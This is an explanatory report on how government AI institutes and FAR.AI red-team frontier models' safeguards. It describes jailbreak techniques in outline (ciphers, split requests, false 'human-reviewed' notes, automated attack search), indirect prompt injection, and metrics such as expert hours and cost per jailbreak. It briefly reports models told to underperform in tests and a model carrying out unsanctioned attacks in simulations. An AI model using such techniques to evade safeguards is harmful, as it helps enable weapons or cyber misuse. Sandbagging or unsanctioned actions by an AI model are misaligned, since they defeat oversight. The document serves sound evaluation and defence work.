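# What a national institute can test about the security and robustness of frontier AI models

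## The properties tested, the institutes that test them, and the access they get

Several governments now run institutes that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in software or work out why a laboratory experiment failed. Others measure security and robustness, meaning how well a model and the product around it withstand deliberate attacks. To measure robustness, the institute's staff attack the system with the company's permission and record how far they get and what it took, a practice security specialists call red-teaming.

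### Four kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, maintains a classification of attacks on AI systems. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, NIST lists evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes the full scheme, and its co-authors included staff of both the American and the British institutes.

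In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In a commonly cited example, a few marks added to a stop sign make a car's vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. Cruder methods also work. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

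Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Spam filters were among the first targets. Researchers showed that an attacker could send spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on it would start to block ordinary mail.

A privacy attack extracts information the system should not reveal, such as whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also include attempts to work out a model's weights (the numbers set during training) from its answers. They exclude breaking into the company's servers and copying the weights, because they leave attacks on the computers that host a model to ordinary cybersecurity.

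Misuse differs from the others because the attacker is the user, and the model may be working well. In a misuse attack, a person might word a request for instructions to make a nerve agent so that it gets around the model's training to refuse. An input that does this is called a jailbreak, or a universal jailbreak if it works across a range of forbidden requests.

These categories overlap. Vassilev and colleagues' detailed index sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, and it lists prompt injection (feeding crafted text to a model) under every goal from disrupting a service to misuse. It lists indirect prompt injection under all of them except misuse. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the crafted text in a web page or an email that an agent (a model acting through tools such as a browser) reads while working for somebody else. The agent may then forward private messages to the attacker.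 The same sentence could in principle serve as a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, or as a hijacking, where the user is the victim.

### The model and the product around it

Three properties are easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Model robustness is how well the model's trained behaviour, chiefly its refusals, withstands attack. System robustness is how well the whole deployed product, including everything the company built around the model, withstands attack.

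*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by about thirty countries, describes safeguards applied in layers. The first layer is training, the second is classifiers (separate models that block inputs or outputs they classify as harmful), and the third is monitoring after release. Companies may also ban accounts that repeatedly try to get around the safeguards. Each layer misses some attacks, and the hope is that another layer will stop them. A jailbreak that works on the model may therefore fail against the whole system, because a classifier blocks the model's answer before it reaches the user.

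The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows little relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Added capability can even reduce robustness, because an attacker can evade a weaker classifier monitoring the model by holding the whole conversation in an obscure language or cipher that only the model can interpret. The institute attributed the differences in robustness to the effort companies had put into building and testing defences.

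A robustness result therefore applies to a particular configuration on a particular date. If a company replaces a classifier without changing the model, earlier results describe a configuration that is no longer in use. When the weights are public, safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, offer little protection because anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

### Why a clean result proves little

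One successful jailbreak proves that a model can be jailbroken, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't be. If a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a large collection and all of them fail, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the attacks in that collection would succeed (the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). This bound doesn't apply to real attackers, because they don't draw from the tester's collection but look for attacks the tester missed, and they need only one that works.

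Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers have defeated defences for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences. Tramèr's group concluded that testing a new defence against well-known attacks is not enough, and that it should also face adaptive attacks, which the tester develops specifically against that defence. A finding of "no jailbreak found" is therefore meaningful only alongside who looked, for how long and with what access. In its *Trends Report*, the British institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

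Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for the widely used methods of modern machine learning. Narrower guarantees do exist, mostly for image classifiers. A classifier f, which gives the label f(x) to a picture x, is provably robust at x within a radius R if f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d shorter than R, where length is the Euclidean distance over all the pixel values.

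Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. The defender runs the classifier on many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and takes the most frequent label as the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability p (more than one half), then no change shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16. That is very small, since turning a single pixel from black to white in a colour picture with values between 0 and 1 is a change of length 1.73. The guarantee holds even for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, though usually for only some of the test pictures. Formal verification, which checks a network's arithmetic by logical methods, scales even worse and supports only certain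 operations.

This approach doesn't work for language. Text has no pixel values that an attacker could change slightly, and how much two texts differ in wording is a poor guide to how much they differ in meaning. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered the same request when the word was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The attacker also doesn't have to stay near any starting text, since a jailbreak can be pages long and resemble nothing anyone has tried. Finally, a proof would need a formal statement of what the model must never do, and nobody has one for "giving serious help with a weapon". Chatbots and agents can therefore be tested only by attacking them and observing their behavior.

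### The institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of the *Trends Report*. Its work on safeguards includes measuring weaknesses and helping companies find and repair them.

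Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. The department presented the change as a break with regulation, and tasked the centre with evaluating commercial AI systems and finding vulnerabilities in both American and foreign ones.

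The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In December, Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Many of the centre's published evaluations carry its older name, CAISI.

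Its present mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls AI systems "SI systems". The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to look for security vulnerabilities in "adversaries'" systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a certain trigger sets off). The mandate mentions backdoors only in connection with foreign systems. For the security of AI systems in general, it refers to guidelines and best practices.

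News reports have raised questions about how independently the centre works. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. In November, an Associated Press story said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. That last point needs some qualification, since NIST lists a draft guide under the centre's new name, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, with comments open until 22 February 2027. But outsiders need to see test results, not just a guide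 to methods, to judge a robustness claim.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024. It is a regulator with legal powers to supervise the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes depend largely on companies' agreement.

An international network connects these bodies with smaller institutes elsewhere, and its members compare methods and run some tests jointly. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

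### Levels of access

What an institute can find depends a good deal on the access the company gives it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about a system beyond its outputs, from white-box attackers, who know everything about it, and call the range between them grey-box. Companies and testers divide this range more finely in their access arrangements.

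An ordinary public account is the lowest level of access. It gives testers the same access as most real attackers, which is enough to show that a jailbreak works on the deployed system. But when an attack fails, testers often cannot tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the request. The company may also ban the account partway through the tests, which can begin only once the product is public.

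Early access to the same system, with bans suspended, removes some of these problems. The institute can run thousands of automated attempts before release, while the company still has time to fix any flaws it finds.

A company can give more access by explaining how its safeguards work or showing the tester each classifier's verdict. Research on image classifiers suggests that such information makes attacks easier to find. An attacker who sees the classifier's confidence score can tell whether each small change to an input helped and build on the changes that did, while one who sees only the final label has to search for the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs with less feedback. Tests with this kind of access come closer to the worst case, though they assume a better-informed attacker than most.

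A helpful-only model is a version without the trained refusals. With the outer safeguards also off, testers can use it to measure capability properly, because a refusal to write malware does not show whether the model could write it. They can also use it as a comparison when judging jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute counts a universal jailbreak as strong when the answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Without a comparison like this, a tester may record a success when the model has complied but its answer is nonsense. If the company leaves the classifiers running around a helpful-only model, the tester can measure what the classifiers stop on their own.

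White-box access lets the tester inspect or change the model's weights and internal activity. The tester can then compute which changes to an input make the model more likely to comply, retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, or search its internal activity for signs of hidden behaviour. Every attacker has this access to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model, tests with this access show what someone who stole the weights could do. Hidden behaviour can still be hard to detect. AISI trained detectors on models' internal activity to catch models that had been told to underperform in tests. The detectors worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one doing a more complex task with tools.

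### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It is the most common figure and the easiest to misread, because it depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, that prompt injection succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. If those tries were independent, the success rate for a single try would be under 7%, and a company could report either figure for the same model. Because some targets give way immediately and others never do, real attempts are not independent, and neither figure can be reliably converted into the other. The rate also depends on which attacks are in the sample, and an old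 set will make a model look more robust than it is if the developers have already seen it.

Testers can instead measure effort as expert hours to a universal jailbreak, which is the time a skilled red-teamer needs to find one attack that works across a whole category of forbidden requests. AISI used this measure for two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours. Unlike a success rate, this measure still distinguishes systems when all of them eventually break. But the result depends on which expert does the test, on luck, and on what is already public. AISI's 10-minute result came from a vulnerability that others had published, and a system that takes seven hours today may take ten minutes once somebody posts the method. If the expert gives up, the hours spent are only a lower bound on the effort needed, and they apply only to that expert's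 way of working.

Money spent is the total cost of the paid labour, rented computing power and model fees needed to reach the goal. Unlike hours, it puts human and automated attackers on the same scale, and it can be compared with what a given criminal group or state could afford. But it also changes with prices. If a company cuts its fees, the same attack with the same number of queries costs less, even though the safeguard has not changed.

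## Expert attempts to break company safeguards

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has not named the two systems behind its figures of 10 minutes and more than 7 hours. Leading companies released them six months apart between 2024 and 2025, and in both tests the expert sought help with biological misuse. An attack published by others worked on the earlier system, but the expert had to invent a new one for the later system. By then, several companies had added layers to their safeguards by training models to reason about the safety rules before answering, monitoring conversations in real time, and putting more work into finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks.

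AISI times how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a high rate of compliance across a set of harmful requests the company has trained the model to refuse. AISI cautions that a compliant answer may still be wrong, or useless to a novice. In its other comparisons, AISI timed how long it took to find a strong universal jailbreak, which gets answers nearly as good as an unprotected model's. This is harder, so times from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

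AISI gives only one search time for each system, and an expert can be lucky. Suppose the expert is equally likely to find a working attack in any minute, so that search times follow an exponential distribution. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the second search would take at least r times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so the chance is 1 in 43, or about 2%, which makes luck alone a poor explanation of the gap. But one 7-hour search is weak evidence about the average time. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 2 hours to about 276 hours. Real experts learn as they go, so these figures are rough.

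The time experts need to break safeguards also varies widely among systems released at about the same time. When AISI compared two recent frontier models on biological misuse, one took far more expert time to break than the other, and basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. AISI points to differences in how much effort companies put into their defences and in which products they choose to give the strongest ones.

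The same model's safeguards also took much longer to break for biology than for other kinds of misuse. Companies build some monitors to catch only one kind of request, so other kinds face only weaker safeguards. Blocking a request also does less harm when few people have a legitimate reason to make it. Hardly anyone needs help making a virus more dangerous, but a security engineer may ask the same question about a software flaw as a criminal. Safeguards were uneven even within one category, where AISI found malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

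Access also affects how easily a model can be broken. AISI broke open-weight models about as fast as poorly defended closed ones, because open-weight models run without outside monitors and basic techniques remove their refusals with little effort. A closed model may also become easier to attack if the company lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). The 7-hour figure comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects on a well-defended closed system, and most combinations of product and subject probably have weaker safeguards.

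### Attack and repair in 2025

In May 2025 AISI began a longer project with OpenAI, in which the safeguards changed during testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the work covered protections against biological misuse. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. CAISI separately tested ChatGPT Agent for vulnerability to hijacking.

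AISI's staff had much more access than a customer gets, including prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of the safety monitor, a model that judges whether an exchange breaks the rules, so after a failed attempt they could see why it had flagged them. OpenAI suspended its account bans for the testers and switched off chosen layers of safeguards so that they could attack one component at a time.

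A team of red-teamers and biosecurity specialists attacked the prototypes and reported what worked. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the team attacked again. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. AISI's team wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the product's engineering, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policy, and further training of the classifiers. AISI also used manual and automated attacks to find a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitors, and OpenAI tested later versions against that set.

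Testing the whole product revealed flaws that testing only the monitor would have missed. In some configurations, harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Improving the classifier would not fix this, because the material never reached it.

According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the project, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary account banned before the attacker finished. This is real progress, though AISI could evidently still find universal attacks. The protection also now relied partly on account bans, which OpenAI had switched off for the tests, so it is an inference that a ban would have come in time. OpenAI does not say how many hours the first or last round took, so the size of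 the improvement is unknown.

Anthropic gave both AISI and CAISI similar access to its Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains these filters on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes tested several versions before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards.

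The testers could attack a range of configurations, from an unprotected model to one with every safeguard running. This let them develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer. They also had descriptions of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits. Perhaps most usefully, they saw the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could build on blocked attempts that had nearly got through.

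With this access, the testers found several kinds of flaw. They got material past early classifiers just by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed it. In other attacks, they disguised harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. They also built a system that refines attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

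Anthropic patched the false-review flaw. A universal jailbreak encoded the conversation so that the classifiers missed it. A patch would have stopped that particular attack but not close variants, so Anthropic also restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class.

A result like this can be more useful to the company than a measure of how long the flaw took to find, because fixing the flaw helps however long an attacker would have needed. It is less useful to an outsider who wants to know how strong the product now is. Anthropic does not report the hours spent, the success rates or the number of flaws, and it does not separate AISI's findings from CAISI's. The automated system had produced its universal jailbreak shortly before Anthropic published, so the classifiers could still be broken at that point.

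### The tests of 2026

In 2026 the published results shifted from biology to hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that AISI attacked the model's safeguards against cyber misuse and found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. The attack took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

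OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside red-teaming campaigns. Companies need to retest old jailbreaks this way, since otherwise they may ship a flaw they already know about. But these retests don't show whether an expert with another six hours would find a new attack. In AISI's case, no independent test established whether the repair had even stopped the attack it was meant to stop.

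AISI then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the system after each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some supported long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Before the July launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

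OpenAI had already spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100-class chip for about 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% in the first campaign and 0% after repairs. Four private red-teaming organisations had also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated all their findings before launch. The fall to 0% shows that the repairs stopped one attack, but AISI kept finding others.

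Cyber misuse seems to remain harder to filter than biological misuse. On difficult test cases, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology material and 80.6% of the harmful cyber material. The two sets of cases differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits what AISI found in 2025.

OpenAI made the model itself more resistant in its next major release, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a wider gap for one set of high-risk biology prompts, 97.3% compared with 5.8%.

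Part of that gap comes from how OpenAI built the test. It had attacker models write prompts to get past GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks of this general kind, although half the test prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in training. The test covers only the model, not the classifiers.

Four private organisations tested the full Astra system with some inside information and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get around the policies and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations for them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the protected system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A system that refused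 everything would pass any jailbreak test, so the share of harmless requests allowed also matters. That share fell from 99% to 95.3%.

The card's account of jailbreak red-teaming includes no test by AISI. In September, UK AISI did publish a finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding concerns what the model does on its own initiative, not whether AISI's experts could still get past the safeguards in a few hours.

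Anthropic now sells one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that stop it doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This could make an institute's work easier, because testers could judge jailbreaks of Fable by comparing the jailbroken model with Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

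Such a comparison could also help settle public disputes. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from the earlier Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the hacker's posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help. Screenshots cannot settle this, so a tester would need to check whether the method works across a whole set of forbidden requests and how the answers compare with those of the less restricted version.

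### Testers who know more than attackers do

Many of these tests were arguably unfair to the companies. Criminals can't read the safety monitor's reasoning or watch a classifier's score change, and they risk losing their accounts. For GPT-5.6, AISI had the monitor's chain of thought, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on the classifiers' labels. OpenAI made the same point about the 2025 project, saying that malicious users would find it much harder to come across some of the failures AISI found. If that is right, an equally skilled outsider might need weeks to do what took AISI six hours.

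The objection is right about the hours. An institute that reports the time from a privileged test as the time a real attacker would need is probably understating it, perhaps by a lot. But the flaws may still matter. A handful of experts have only days or weeks to search, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, and the experts' inside information partly makes up for that difference. Once somebody posts a jailbreak, others can copy it, as in the 10-minute test.

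Attackers don't always need inside information. AISI has since developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that beats deployed classifiers with black-box access. Having inside information doesn't guarantee success either, judging by the four organisations that had some for Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's bar.

To measure the effect of privileged access directly, an institute would have to run the same test with and without it. Each condition would need different experts, because someone who had found an attack in one could reuse it in the other. Each would also need several experts, because the time taken to find an attack varies so much. The GPT-5.6 card gives AISI's results only for privileged access.

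### From hours to risk

A government couldn't tell from a measurement of seven hours alone whether a product is safe enough to release, even if the measurement were fair. UK AISI published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025 and an example safety case in May. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and describes them. It then gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all this is enough.

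The first step is to decide what the red-teamers should look for. Anthropic, for example, is most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain. Its plan for preventing them includes classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen and more powerful ones that look for jailbreak attempts afterwards. By this standard, getting one vague answer to one forbidden question does not show that the safeguards fail.

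The example safety case then connects the red-teamers' results to risk. The developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and feeds the estimate into a model of how many would-be attackers that effort would put off. A much simplified version of the calculation is

R = N × q(h) × u

Here N is the number of people a year who would try to use the model for a catastrophic attack, q(h) is the share of them who would get past a barrier of h hours, and u is how much the model's help raises each person's chance of success. R is the expected number of extra successful attacks a year.

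In an example with invented figures, N is 200 and u is 0.001. If a barrier that takes 10 minutes to break stops only a tenth of these people, q is 0.9 and R is 0.18, or about one extra attack every five or six years. If a barrier that takes an expert seven hours to break stops all but 5% of them, R falls to 0.01, or one extra attack every hundred years. But if somebody posts a working jailbreak once a year and the company takes two weeks to close it, the barrier takes only a few minutes to break during those two weeks, and R for the year rises from 0.01 to about 0.017. The argument should therefore cover how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks as well as how strong the barrier is.

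Red-teaming supplies only h. In this example the safeguards cut the risk eighteenfold, but that factor comes entirely from the assumed values of q, and nobody has good data on how many would-be mass murderers would give up after a few hours of frustration. The developer also has to estimate how long a novice would take from the time taken by an expert with inside information. AISI expected a novice to take far longer than its own expert did, but did not estimate how much longer. A safety case makes these guesses explicit, so critics can dispute each one separately.

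The value of u also depends on what other models are available. If another company's model gives the same help with weaker safeguards, strong safeguards on this one mostly send attackers elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the most capable systems are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare, for instance by using the same abilities to strengthen their own systems. Less protected models with those abilities will probably appear later, since the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly.

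Companies have also begun to grade jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do. Anthropic has published a draft severity framework that it worked on with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its models to secure their software. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and two of its four measures are how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broad that gain is. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system. Shared grades would make it easier to compare an institute's findings across companies, which is hard while each company defines a serious jailbreak in its own way.

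### What a jailbroken model can still do

A developer might argue that u is low because jailbreaks damage the model's performance. A model that has to decode a cipher and play a role while answering a hard question may answer it badly. Earlier researchers measured such losses and called them the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the tax still applies to the strongest models.

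The researchers, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty programme, from red-teamers at the British and American institutes, and from published research. Nineteen of them used ciphers. The team tested each jailbreak on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology and laboratory work. Because the questions had known answers, the team could compare accuracy with and without the jailbreak. They expressed the loss of accuracy as a share of the original score, so a fall from 60% to 40% correct counts as a loss of one third. To imitate an attacker seeking the best performance from the model, they tried ten ways of asking for each combination and kept the best result.

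Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Much of the difference came from the ciphers, some of which Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 could not. Models lost more on questions that need reasoning than on those that mainly need recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on a set about hazardous biology.

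Averages over 28 jailbreaks may also understate the danger, because an attacker needs only the best one. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6's loss of capability was just 2%. The same attack got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on the three models they protect. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume in their safety cases that jailbreaks will meaningfully reduce a model's capability.

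The method is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. Keeping the best of ten results captures some lucky scores, and a real attacker, who doesn't know the right answers, can't be sure which way of asking worked best. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from the weeks of troubleshooting that building a weapon would involve. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so the loss may still be substantial for longer work.

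The GPT-5.6 tests suggest the opposite, at least for hacking. AISI's jailbreaks supported long agent tasks and appeared to preserve the model's scores on public benchmarks of offensive hacking. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search lowered the model's CyberGym score by less than one percentage point. A developer could still claim that a particular jailbreak reduces a model's performance after measuring the effect, but an attacker would then have good reason to look for another jailbreak.

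## What a jailbreak costs an attacker

Hours of expert work are hard to compare across companies, because the experts, their access and the forbidden requests differ from test to test. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against models from four companies and estimated what it would cost to break each one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

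### The same attacks on four companies' models

The attacker in this test has public access to the models and FAR.AI's software, but no inside information. The attacker wants a method that works across a whole subject, and can switch to another company's model if the attack on the first one fails.

FAR.AI gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three contain the forbidden request, for instance inside a role play or a half-finished document. The rest strengthen or disguise it, with a false claim of authority, a translation, or a fixed follow-up message. The blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, of which FAR.AI tried 1,500. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from blocks that tend to work.

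All 1,500 attacks are static, meaning nobody adjusts them in response to what the model does. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

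FAR.AI tested the attacks using 360 forbidden requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. The remaining attacks had to work on half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. An attack that passed this last stage in any subject counted as a universal jailbreak.

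An AI model graded the answers on whether they complied, whether they addressed the request, and how many of the expected harmful details they contained. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the grader by labelling 600 answers, and it agreed with them 89% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 attacks the red-teamer assembled, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the two models FAR.AI had tested two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

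A newer model did not always have better safeguards. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

### How FAR.AI calculates the price

FAR.AI's headline costs per universal jailbreak are $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each is the amount spent on random search against that model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

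But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to make sure it is reliable. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

In this version, the attacker tests each attack on eight requests and runs the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimated cost also rises if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten variants of one trick give an attacker fewer chances than ten different tricks. Outside biology, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either model.

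The two methods give different results for where Grok is weakest. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as the cheapest subject to jailbreak, at $24. Under the second method, cyber costs $206, making it the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok was jailbroken. But the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, so it deserves more trust than any single price.

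For Fable and Sol, FAR.AI could give only a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 randomly drawn attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of the whole collection would succeed, though in a collection of 100 million that could still be almost 300,000 attacks. From this FAR.AI calculated that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if there is one. The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched, so twice as many failed attacks would have doubled it, even with the same safeguards. It is also the same for both models, so it can't be used to tell which is harder to break.

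The biology results are also weakened by the grader, which missed a third of the successful biology attacks in the hand-labelled sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. Some attacks on Grok 4.3 did clear the bar, so the grader's miss rate must have been lower for those. FAR.AI's staff also read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful attacks after rechecking disputed cases, which gives some reassurance about the stronger models.

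FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and it did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreaks and whether the model still answers harmless questions.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that FAR.AI's results don't comprehensively assess Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. The price does measure only how easily an attacker can find a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed also grading jailbreaks by their scope and the capability they unlock (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). But differences in severity don't explain why FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini but not Sol, since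 it used the same requests and the same standard for both.

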